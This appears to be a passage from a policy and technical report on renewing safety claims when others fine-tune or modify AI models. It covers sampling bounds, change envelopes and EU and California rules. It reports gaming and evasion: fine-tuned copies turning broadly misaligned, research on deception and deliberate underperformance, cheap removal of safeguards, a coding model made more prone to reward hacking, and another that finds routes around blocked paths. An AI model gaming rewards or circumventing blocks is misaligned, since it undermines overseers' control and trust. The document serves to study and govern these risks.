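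The claim about R_B has to be tested, because even well-intentioned training on good data can produce a misaligned copy. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) examines how training on well-behaved answers can cause misbehavior on other subjects. The researchers measured how fine-tuning had shifted a model's internal representation of the training questions, then added the average shift to the original model as it processed unrelated questions. This produced significantly more misalignment than a random shift did. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on the top-rated human answers to chemistry questions from a public website. Those models also became broadly misaligned, though less so than models trained on the lowest-rated answers.

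### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose people have made 10,000 variants of a model. A developer picks 300 at random, tests them and finds no bad ones. (The figures in this example and the next are invented.) If a share q of all the variants is bad, the chance of missing every bad one is about (1 − q)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

After a clean sample, the 10,000 variants could therefore still include as many as 100 bad ones. If there were more, the developer would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. *R-BED* gives the same formula for any run of tests without a failure. At 95% confidence, 29 clean trials put the failure rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%.

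The calculation assumes that the developer recognizes a bad variant whenever it tests one. If the tests catch only half of the bad variants, the chance of finding none becomes (1 − q/2)³⁰⁰, and the bound rises to about 2%. But to show that one variant fails on fewer than 0.1% of actions, the developer needs 2,995 trials of that variant without a failure, or about 900,000 for all 300 variants.

Clean trials, in which the harm doesn't occur, are also weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a harm occurs at some rate with the hypothesis that it occurs half as often. At a rate of 1%, 138 clean trials halve the odds in favor of the higher rate, and 458 cut them to a tenth. Halving the rate roughly doubles the number of trials needed. If the developer is worried about one bad variant in 10,000, it would need almost 14,000 clean trials to halve the odds,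 so testing all 10,000 variants would take fewer trials.

### Counting use instead of copies

A bound on the share of bad variants can give a misleading picture of the harm, because some variants do far more work than others. Suppose the 10,000 variants include exactly 100 bad ones, which happen to be popular:

| | 9,900 ordinary variants | 100 bad variants |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by each variant | 1,000 | 100,000 |
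| Failure rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| Total actions | 9.9 million | 10 million |
| Bad actions | 9,900 | 500,000 |

The bad variants make up 1% of the copies and cause 98% of the bad actions. A random sample of 300 copies would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The average variant fails on 0.15% of its actions, but 2.6% of all actions are bad because the bad variants take many more actions than the others.

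A developer could correctly claim that "99% of variants meet our limit of 0.1%". If it based the claim on use instead, it would have to say that variants meeting the limit carry out just under half of all actions, which is much closer to what users experience.

Sampling variants by use also finds the bad ones far more efficiently. If the developer picks an action at random and tests the variant that took it, that variant has about an even chance of being bad. Ten such draws would include no bad variant about once in a thousand attempts. A company that hosts the variants can sample this way from its own records.

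The same approach can limit the risk from failures that nobody thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes an evaluator who examines randomly drawn sessions and keeps a list of the types of failure she has seen. If N sessions in total include N_k with failures of type k, the share of sessions with a type of failure she has not yet seen is

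Σ N_k / N, summed over the unseen types.

She cannot calculate this directly, but she can put an upper bound on it. If she has seen many types of failure exactly once, that suggests more types remain unseen. The paper tested its method on 4,961 recorded sessions, for which the true share was known, by simulating 1,000 evaluations of 3,000 sessions each.

Shares of use don't reflect severity. An agent may delete a company's only database in a single session, which would barely affect any of these percentages. For harms that serious, the developer has to weight actions by the damage they could do, or make a separate claim that allows no failures in its tests.

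### Finding a representative sample

These calculations require the developer to sample from the variants people use. A host has a list of these variants, although next year's customers may train on different data. A publisher of weights has no such list, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the spread and use of open models can be hard to track.

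Developers could test modified models from public repositories. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that families of fine-tuned models vary widely in size and structure. But a repository may omit the kind of variant a developer most needs to test. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' conversations has good reason not to upload the result.

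*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes one such sample. It consists of 213 downloaded adapters that other people had trained, 121 for Qwen3-14B and 92 for Gemma3-12B. They include adapters for a legal assistant, a tweet generator and a model that talks like a pirate. But many came from researchers, and some have names that suggest their makers were studying deception, insecure code or deliberate underperformance. One group made 17 of the 121 Qwen adapters, and 11 of those appear to be snapshots from a single training run.

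If all 11 snapshots pass a test, the developer learns little more than it would from one. The formula for a clean sample assumes 11 independent draws, so it gives a bound that is too tight. Yoshida and colleagues allowed for this in their experiments by never splitting one owner's adapters between training and test data. A developer could similarly sample owners, then take one variant from each.

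Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to be more alike than a parent and its child. They compared the models' descriptions and recorded traits, so the finding may not extend to behavior. If it does, test results from one fine-tuned model may predict its siblings' behavior better than results from the parent, but testing each additional sibling adds less new information.

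Adversarial variants need a different kind of test because the people who make them are looking for the worst result. Suppose one training recipe in 10,000 produces a dangerous copy. A random sample of 300 recipes would include no such recipe 97% of the time, but an attacker can keep searching or use a recipe that someone else has published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious actors are still a concern. The variants most likely to do deliberate harm may therefore be rare in a random sample.

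For these variants, a developer learns more from a skilled red team than from passive tests. In an illustration by Kaur, a red-team campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign therefore cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. A passive test for a harm that occurs at a rate of 0.1% would need roughly 4,400 clean trials to provide as much evidence. For an open model, "safe" has to mean something like "too expensive to make harmful", because a red team with an unlimited budget would succeed against any capable model.

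### Can tests of the original predict its variants?

If good results on the original reliably predicted good variants, the developer could avoid most of this work. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested this possibility with 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy and sabotage. For each combination, they asked whether fine-tuning had raised the rate of misbehavior by more than harmless training usually does. They then scored different ways of predicting the answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. (The score is the probability that a case in which misbehavior rose gets a higher forecast than one in which it did not.)

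The original model's rate of misbehavior scored 0.41 as a predictor, slightly worse than chance. This suggests that a developer cannot use the original's test score to forecast how much worse a variant will be. It doesn't mean that badly behaved models make safer copies. The 0.41 is partly due to the researchers measuring the increase from the starting rate, since models that started higher tended to show smaller increases.

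Zhang and colleagues instead examined the original model's activations. They wanted to know why a misaligned copy answers some questions harmfully and others normally, and whether those activations could predict which questions would get harmful answers. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice or insecure code. The test questions were either 1,414 ordinary user requests or 320 items from a harmfulness benchmark.

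Before fine-tuning, the researchers ran each question through the original model and recorded its activations a at one layer. They chose 150 random directions d and calculated (a·d)² for each, which gave 150 numbers per question. A regression then learned to predict, from those numbers, how harmless the fine-tuned copy's answers to the question would be on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured its success with

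R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the actual score for a question, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average score. On questions held back from the regression, the original's activations gave values of R² between about 0.22 and 0.52. In other words, they accounted for roughly a quarter to a half of the variation between questions. The typical error fell from about 24 to 27 points, for a forecaster who always guesses the average, to about 16 to 21.

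This is evidence that the original partly determines where its copies will go wrong. But the regression learned from the scores of a fine-tuned copy, so somebody had to make and test that copy before the regression could predict its scores on other questions. The study did not test whether the regression could predict the behavior of a variant that nobody had made yet, which a claim about a whole release requires. The study also covered only three combinations of model, training data and test questions, one family of models, low-rank adapters, and one layer at a time. Zhang and colleagues add that the original does not determine everything, because different training datasets did not produce nearly identical scores. For now, the method might help a tester choose revealing questions for a second round of tests.

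The training data was a better source of predictions. Chen and colleagues built a forecaster in which one language model searches the dataset for harmful patterns and another rates how strongly those patterns push a model toward each kind of misbehavior. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with the original model's rate of that misbehavior and how often it followed fine-tuning in other cases. The forecaster scored 0.80 on models and datasets it had not seen. Leading language models that were just given a sample of the data and asked for a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

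Even the better forecaster got about three cases in ten wrong on a test with equal numbers of each outcome. The researchers also measured misbehavior with multiple-choice questions, which may not match what a model does in conversation, and used only small datasets of 1,000 examples. A provider could reasonably use such a forecast to decide which customers' copies to examine most closely, but shouldn't skip testing a copy because of it.

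Averages from earlier variants are not an adequate replacement either. Yoshida and colleagues gave their 213 fine-tuned models 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories and compared the answers with those of the original models. On average, the fine-tuned models were riskier in many categories, but both families were safer on copyright infringement. The spread between individual models was often larger than the average change, so an average increase in risk would poorly predict the change in any one copy.

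The researchers also trained the models to describe how their own safety had changed. On models and categories absent from this training, the best method correctly identified Qwen variants as safer, riskier or unchanged 56% of the time, and Gemma variants 52% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 48% of the time for Qwen and 51% for Gemma. These self-reports require few resources, but they are not yet accurate enough to replace a test.

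### Drawing a change envelope

A change envelope is a stated class of modifications for which a developer says a safety claim holds without a new assessment. The developer can then apply the claim to variants that do not exist yet, if they resemble the ones already tested.

An envelope needs limits that a customer can check before making a change. These can limit the amount of training, but the content of the data matters at least as much. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of dataset accounted for about 33% of the variation in whether misbehavior increased, the choice of model for 19%, and the kind of misbehavior for 8%, with the rest coming from interactions and noise. A limit of 5,000 examples would still allow all of them to be bad medical advice, so the developer also has to specify what the examples may contain.

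For the medical assistant in the earlier examples, an envelope might cover copies that customers make under these conditions:

- The customer starts from a named version of the original and fine-tunes it once, with an adapter of rank 16 or less.
- The training data consists of at most 5,000 customer service conversations, none of which contains medical advice.
- The customer does not steer the copy, merge it with another model or give it new tools.

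The claim also needs triggers, which are events that require a new test before anyone relies on it again. Going outside any of the limits is one. Others could include:

- A short standard test shows that a copy fails noticeably more often than the original.
- A forecast based on the training data exceeds a set level of risk.
- Someone reports a serious failure by a copy inside the envelope.
- Researchers discover a new way in which ordinary data can cause the harmful behavior.

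Limits on the change catch problems that the developer foresaw. The short test and the incident reports are meant to catch problems the developer did not foresee, such as a dataset that looks harmless but makes the copy worse. All three measures work only if someone notices the trigger. A host can check every copy automatically, but a publisher of weights can only tell users what to look for.

To support the claim, the developer has to train copies of the model on many datasets that fit the description. It should choose some datasets at random, some at the limits, such as the largest permitted dataset and adapter, and some because a red team expects them to cause trouble. The worst result may not occur at the limits. In the steering experiment by Cao and colleagues, moderate steering did more harm than strong steering.

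A sample cannot prove that every copy in the envelope is safe. If 300 randomly chosen copies all pass, the developer can say with 95% confidence that about 99% of copies made in the same way would pass. If one fails, the developer may be able to redraw the envelope to exclude whatever caused the failure. It then needs a fresh sample, because it used the old one to decide where to draw the boundary. Otherwise it could exclude each failure as it appeared and always end up with an envelope that its own tests support.

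### Putting a price on a harmful variant

A cost claim can cover modifications outside the envelope, including malicious ones. To test it, the developer gives a red team a budget of at least b to make a harmful copy and reports whether the team succeeded. If the team fails, that is evidence only about the methods it tried, so the claim should name those methods. Qi, Wei and colleagues similarly advise confining claims about durability to defined threats.

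A developer that states the price of producing a harmful copy should also state what that price includes. Suppose one training run costs $200, and one recipe in 50 yields a harmful copy that still works well. Someone who has to find such a recipe would expect to spend $10,000 on training runs, but anyone who learns it from that person would pay only $200. A developer that reports only the $10,000 leaves out the lower cost to later attackers.

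A claim about the cost of an attack needs a date, because prices also change. If the cost of computing halves every two years, an attack that costs $1 million today will cost $250,000 in four years, even if nobody improves the method.

### One claim for three kinds of release

Suppose a developer begins with the claim "The assistant rarely gives harmful medical advice." This claim doesn't specify which assistant it covers, how rare the harmful advice is, or which prompts it applies to. The versions below, which use invented figures, are precise enough to test.

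For a closed service that nobody outside can modify:

> Version 4.1 of the assistant, with the instructions and filters in use on October 1, gives harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of medical questions of the kind users asked in September.

The developer could support this claim by randomly sampling 3,000 medical questions from September's use and finding no harmful answers. That gives the 0.1% bound with 95% confidence, provided the graders recognize harmful advice. The original is the only model in R, so the claim covers the whole release until the developer changes the version, the instructions or the filters.

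For a fine-tuning service:

> Every customer's copy in service gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of medical questions like those its own users ask. The host tests each copy before it enters service and again after any further training.

A host can claim that every modified copy it runs has a failure rate below 1%, because it refuses to run copies that fail its test. If it tests only one copy, 299 answers without a failure are enough for 95% confidence. Testing many copies requires more answers from each, because a copy with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-question test. If customers submitted 200 such copies, about 10 would pass. To be 95% confident about 1,000 copies at once, the host can divide the permitted 5% error equally among them. Each copy must then give 986 answers without a failure, about three times as many as when testing one copy.

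For an open release:

> The published weights, unmodified and run at the recommended settings, give harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of medical questions of the kind tested. About 99% of copies made within the stated envelope give harmful answers to fewer than 1% of these questions. The claim does not cover other copies. Anyone can cheaply train a copy that gives harmful medical advice.

To support the first sentence, the developer needs the same 3,000 clean answers as for the closed service. To support the second, it would fine-tune 300 copies on randomly chosen datasets that fit the envelope and ask each copy at least 299 questions. The developer cannot add a claim about the share of use because it will not know how many people run each copy. The last sentence leaves the deliberately harmful copies to the rest of the safety case.

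A pharmacy that reads the open claim can tell whether the claim covers a model trained on the pharmacy's own data. Its customer service conversations include medical advice, so a copy trained on them falls outside the envelope, and the developer's 300 clean copies are not evidence that this one is safe.

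## Who must renew the safety claim when someone else modifies the model?

The pharmacy knows that the developer's tests do not cover its copy, but it still needs to know whether the copy is safe. The developer could not test the copy before releasing the original because nobody had made the copy yet. If the pharmacy runs the copy on its own computers, the developer will not test it afterwards either. The pharmacy could test the copy itself, but it may not know what data the original was trained on, which safeguards further training might weaken or how to test the copy well, and the law may not require it to find out.

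*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines how governments could close this gap. It calls anyone who modifies another company's model a downstream developer, and the company that built the original the upstream developer. There are many downstream developers, ranging from individuals to multinationals. The number of organizations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 late that year.

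Williams and colleagues found few verified cases in which a modified model caused concrete harm. They suggest that harm is hard to trace to a modification, and that journalists tend to report the misuse of a system without asking whether anyone had modified its model. In 2025, the argument for new rules therefore depended mainly on experiments like those in earlier sections.

### Assigning the duty

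A regulator could directly require downstream developers to register, update the model's documentation, test the modified copy, restore damaged safeguards or report incidents. It could then act against a dangerous copy without waiting for the upstream developer to do so. But the rules would cover thousands of small companies, some of which would give up modifying models or ignore the rules. There may also be too few experts to write a good safety case for each copy.

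Duties on upstream developers would cover far fewer companies, most of them well funded. These companies might have to test likely modifications before release, vet customers, monitor fine-tuning jobs, forbid certain changes or leave a margin in the safety case for changes customers will probably make. Many of these duties are impractical for open-weight models. Even where they are practical, they could do harm, because a company that is responsible for its customers' changes has a reason to forbid all changes.

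A government could instead publish voluntary guidance and leave the rest to tort law, which lets injured people sue those who carelessly harm them. Courts can deal with dangers that no legislator foresaw. But they act only after someone has been harmed, and a patient who received bad advice would struggle to prove that either company had been careless. A contract between the two companies can also decide which of them pays.

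Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for upstream and downstream developers now. They also recommend that any government regulating upstream developers' risk assessments require those developers to consider modifications. They would add duties for some downstream developers if modified models still caused enough harm.

In aviation, the company that makes the change must renew the safety claim. Anyone who wants to modify a certified aircraft, for instance by fitting new wingtips, needs a supplemental type certificate. To get one, the company must test how the change affects the whole aircraft, not just the new part. A fundamental redesign may need a new certificate. This system probably works because the companies that modify aircraft are specialists who expect to do such tests, unlike a pharmacy that uploads its chat transcripts to a fine-tuning service.

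### Which changes should trigger a new assessment

Few people would want a full assessment after every modification, so a rule needs a trigger. Williams and colleagues compare many possible triggers, including these four:

| Trigger | Example | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used | The modification takes more than a set share of the original training computation | It misses cheap changes, such as removing safeguards, and people can stop just below the limit |
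| Type of data | The new data concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | It is hard to separate such data from ordinary biology, and the rule covers only fine-tuning |
| Capability gain | The modified model performs new tasks or scores much higher on benchmarks | Somebody has to make and test the model before anyone knows whether the rule applies |
| Lost conditions | The conditions under which the developer made its safety case no longer hold | The same as for capability gain |

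The first three triggers detect dangerous abilities much better than bad tendencies. The pharmacy used little computing and no weapons data, and its copy of the model gained no notable ability. The same is true of the fine-tuning on insecure code that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, so neither modification would have triggered an assessment.

The fourth trigger could catch both, because a safety case can include conditions about propensity. For example, the change envelope in the previous section excludes medical advice from the training data, and the pharmacy can check its data before training. This removes much of the weakness shown in the table. But the trigger is only as good as the conditions in the safety case, so the upstream developer has to state them clearly and publish them.

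Williams and colleagues sketch a rule that would apply only to someone who modifies a model that is already regulated. That person would have to register if they intentionally or knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or had other reason to believe that the modification could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the upstream developer, a large capability gain in a high-risk field or heavy use of computing power. They would also have to show either that the modification had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that new safeguards dealt with it. The regulator could grant an exemption if the upstream developer had shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

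Accidental damage is harder to fit into this scheme. The pharmacy did not knowingly alter any safeguards, so the rule would apply to it only if it had another reason for concern. A clear warning from the developer about medical data would be such a reason, if the regulator counted bad medical advice as an unacceptable risk. Without the warning, the pharmacy could release its copy in good faith and would not have to test it.

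### The European one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. Under the Act, modifying a model can create a new one, but the Act does not specify when the person who modified it becomes a provider. The European Commission (2025) specified this in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

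A downstream developer becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which broadly means large-scale risk from the most capable models. As a guide, the European Commission compares amounts of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. If C₀ is the compute used for the original and Cₘ the compute used for the modification, the test is

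Cₘ > C₀ / 3.

If the downstream developer cannot find out or estimate C₀, the limit depends on whether the original counts as a model with systemic risk. If it does, the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the level at which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities (10²⁵). If it does not, the limit is about 3.3 × 10²², a third of the level at which a model is presumed to be general-purpose (10²³).

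The fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. If an open model was trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the systemic-risk level, someone who knows that figure can use up to 3 × 10²⁴ operations to modify it before becoming a provider. The limit is 90 times lower for someone who cannot learn or estimate the figure. An upstream developer that publishes its training compute therefore considerably reduces uncertainty for downstream developers.

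A new provider's ordinary duties, such as documenting the modification and summarizing the new training data, cover only its own changes. But if the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too. The new provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The reason given in the guidelines is that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how so large a modification will change the systemic risk.

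This reasoning makes sense for large changes but doesn't cover small ones. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times training data, so when a developer trains the same model further, the ratio of new to original compute is about the ratio of new to original data. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a downstream developer would reach the limit at about 5 trillion. If each of the 6,000 insecure-code examples has 500 tokens, one pass through them takes 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of the limit. The rule tracks how much a modification could add to a model's abilities, but it is almost unrelated to how much the modification could change the model's tendencies.

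According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the limit is deliberately high so that downstream developers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and most companies can adapt models without heavy paperwork. The pharmacy would not become the provider of a new model, but it might still have duties as the provider of an AI system, in this case the chatbot it built around the model.

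The original provider keeps its duties for some variants. The guidelines treat whatever a provider does to its own model after the main training run, before or after launch, as development of the same model, so a provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing it through every update. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's service, officials must decide case by case whether the customer or the provider modified it, and who controls the weights may be an important factor. That could make the provider responsible for its customers' copies, which fits its ability to test and withdraw them.

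The developer of a model without systemic risk can avoid some documentation duties by releasing it under a free and open-source license. Such a license must let anyone alter the model without restriction, although it may include proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses. A developer might therefore lose the exemption if its license forbade changes outside a change envelope. It could publish the envelope as advice instead, but it would then have no means of enforcing it.

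The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. The compute figures may change, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. According to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission also says that duties may shift depending on how extensively a model is modified and who controls the resulting system.

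Separate rules on modification apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in sensitive areas of life. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a European think tank, describes guidelines being prepared on what counts as a "substantial modification" of such a system and how companies along the supply chain share responsibility. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law dated July 27, 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties to late 2027 or 2028.

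### Foreseeable modifications in the EU code and in California

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with the Act. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that, for open models, the code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. The code's safety chapter also lists fine-tuning attacks among those that safeguards should withstand, taking into account how the developer releases the model. Read strictly, this provision would be hard for any open release to satisfy, since tampering succeeded against all 21 models in TAMPERBENCH.

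California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, deals mainly with a developer's own changes. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations at first and another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the threshold. A developer of such a model must also publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version. But a company that lightly fine-tunes another company's model does not become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the compute the company itself used. Most open models fall outside the law. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* notes that only a few models, all closed, are known or projected to exceed 10²⁶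 operations.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring the first developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the model's derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A fine-tuned copy would have counted as a derivative unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Above those thresholds, the copy would have been a new model with its own responsible developer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by size and cost regardless of how people used them.

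SB 1047 and the European guidelines both use compute to decide when a modified model gets a new responsible developer, but they treat smaller changes differently. Under SB 1047, the original developer would have remained responsible for slightly modified copies. Under the European guidelines, a company that makes a small modification to another company's model takes on no duties as a model provider, and the Commission does not simply treat that modification as part of the original model's lifecycle. As a result, no one may have a clear duty to test a misaligned copy as a model if it was made with little compute.

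### Composer 2 and SWE-2

In early 2026, Cursor released Composer 2 without at first saying which model it was built on. Users discovered that it was a version of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, further trained with reinforcement learning. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed this and said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model. A Cursor co-founder called the omission a mistake.

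If the base accounts for a share s of the total compute, the later training used (1 − s)/s times as much as the base. For s = 1/4, the ratio is 3, nine times the European limit of one third. Robinson's figure was informal, but the ratio exceeds one third whenever s is below three quarters, so the figure would have to be badly wrong to change the result. Even if the base had supplied half the compute, Cursor's ratio would have been three times the limit.

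That does not settle whether Cursor is legally the provider of a new model. The guidelines set their own method for counting training compute, which may differ from Robinson's, and the one-third figure is only an indication of a significant change. The duties apply only if the company puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. A model that writes code would usually qualify as general-purpose, but Cursor could argue that Composer is too specialized. Cursor's duties would be much heavier if the base model counted as a model with systemic risk.

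Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026, started from the same version of Kimi. Cursor trained it on 25 times as many artificial coding tasks as were used to train its predecessor, and warned that this had made it more prone to reward hacking, which means earning a reward in training without doing the task as intended. Cursor found this change in propensity with its own monitoring tools, and Moonshot could not have found it by testing Kimi. A company that does most of the training itself should be the one to renew the safety claim.

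Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a similar case. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion parameters. SWE-2 scored 50.0% on one coding benchmark, up from Kimi K3's 44.2%, and 73.0% on another, up from 68.5%. Whether five or six points is a "marked improvement" is a matter of judgment, so a capability trigger can leave a company unsure of its duties. Readers also can't tell from the gains how much compute the training took, because a small amount of well-chosen training can raise a score more than a large amount of poor training.

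The change in behavior may matter more for a safety claim. Cognition says SWE-2 is more likely to look for another route when the obvious one is blocked. In one case, a connection to a data source was unavailable, so the model reconstructed the data from a Slack channel it already had permission to read. Cognition describes this as resourcefulness within the user's boundaries, which is accurate in this example. But an evaluator would want to know what SWE-2 does when someone has blocked the route on purpose. They can't learn that from Moonshot's tests of Kimi K3, because the later training changed this tendency.

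### Replacing the safety document

Under the safety card proposal introduced earlier, anyone who modifies a model would have to update or replace its card, not copy it word for word. The card would list the model's ancestors and any models that generated its training data, so Composer 2's users would have learned about Kimi from the start. Merging, distillation and alignment retraining would each require a new safety evaluation. After any other fine-tuning, the modifier would have to at least spot-check the most important situations.

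A small company can afford a spot check, but as the EMERGE results showed, a short list of questions can easily miss a change. The pharmacy would need to choose its questions well, and the upstream developer is more likely to know which ones to ask.

Current model documentation is a weak starting point for renewing a safety claim. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, but a quarter of them had no safety section, and only 21% had an acceptable-use policy. About 61% had permissive licenses, which leave little legal room for such a policy. Models with more downloads did not have better safety documentation.

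The paper concedes that developers may report selectively and that legal enforcement would be difficult. It proposes that repositories should display well-documented models more prominently and remove those repeatedly linked to misuse. This could influence people who publish their modified copies, but not a pharmacy that never uploads one.

### Who should answer for foreseeable variants

Companies that publish open weights have good reasons to resist responsibility for copies they cannot track or withdraw. Meta opposed SB 1047 partly because it thought the bill would discourage open releases. If a developer is responsible for whatever others do to its model, its safest course is to keep the weights private, which would prevent pharmacies, university researchers and start-ups from adapting the model. Williams and colleagues warn that strict duties on upstream developers could strengthen the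 largest companies and encourage them to monitor customers closely. Özcan and colleagues favor conditions on open release but acknowledge its benefits, citing nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before.

People who would hold the original developer responsible reply that only it can act before the weights become public, and that it usually has more money and knowledge than those who modify its model. Özcan and colleagues would allow the open release of advanced models only with credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks. They point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A developer that has read the research on fine-tuning can't plausibly claim that it didn't foresee someone removing its model's refusals within a day.

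Much of the disagreement is about what "foreseeable" means. A developer can't foresee the pharmacy's copy, but it can foresee that some customers will train on service transcripts. It can make 50 such copies before release and count how many become unsafe. Training on the scale of Composer 2 is harder to anticipate, because the result depends on methods and data that only the second company has. The first developer is therefore better placed to study common, cheap modifications, and the second company to study large, unusual ones. Current European rules recognize the second company's role more clearly than the first developer's.

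Even a developer that has studied 50 copies can't tell whether the pharmacy's copy is among the bad ones. If that copy runs on the pharmacy's computers, only the pharmacy can test it, regardless of who would be to blame for a failure. The developer can make testing much easier. Williams and colleagues suggest that upstream developers provide or recommend tests for modified models. If the developer published the medical questions and grading instructions it used for the original, the pharmacy could run them on its copy in an afternoon, add some questions from its own customers, and compare the results.
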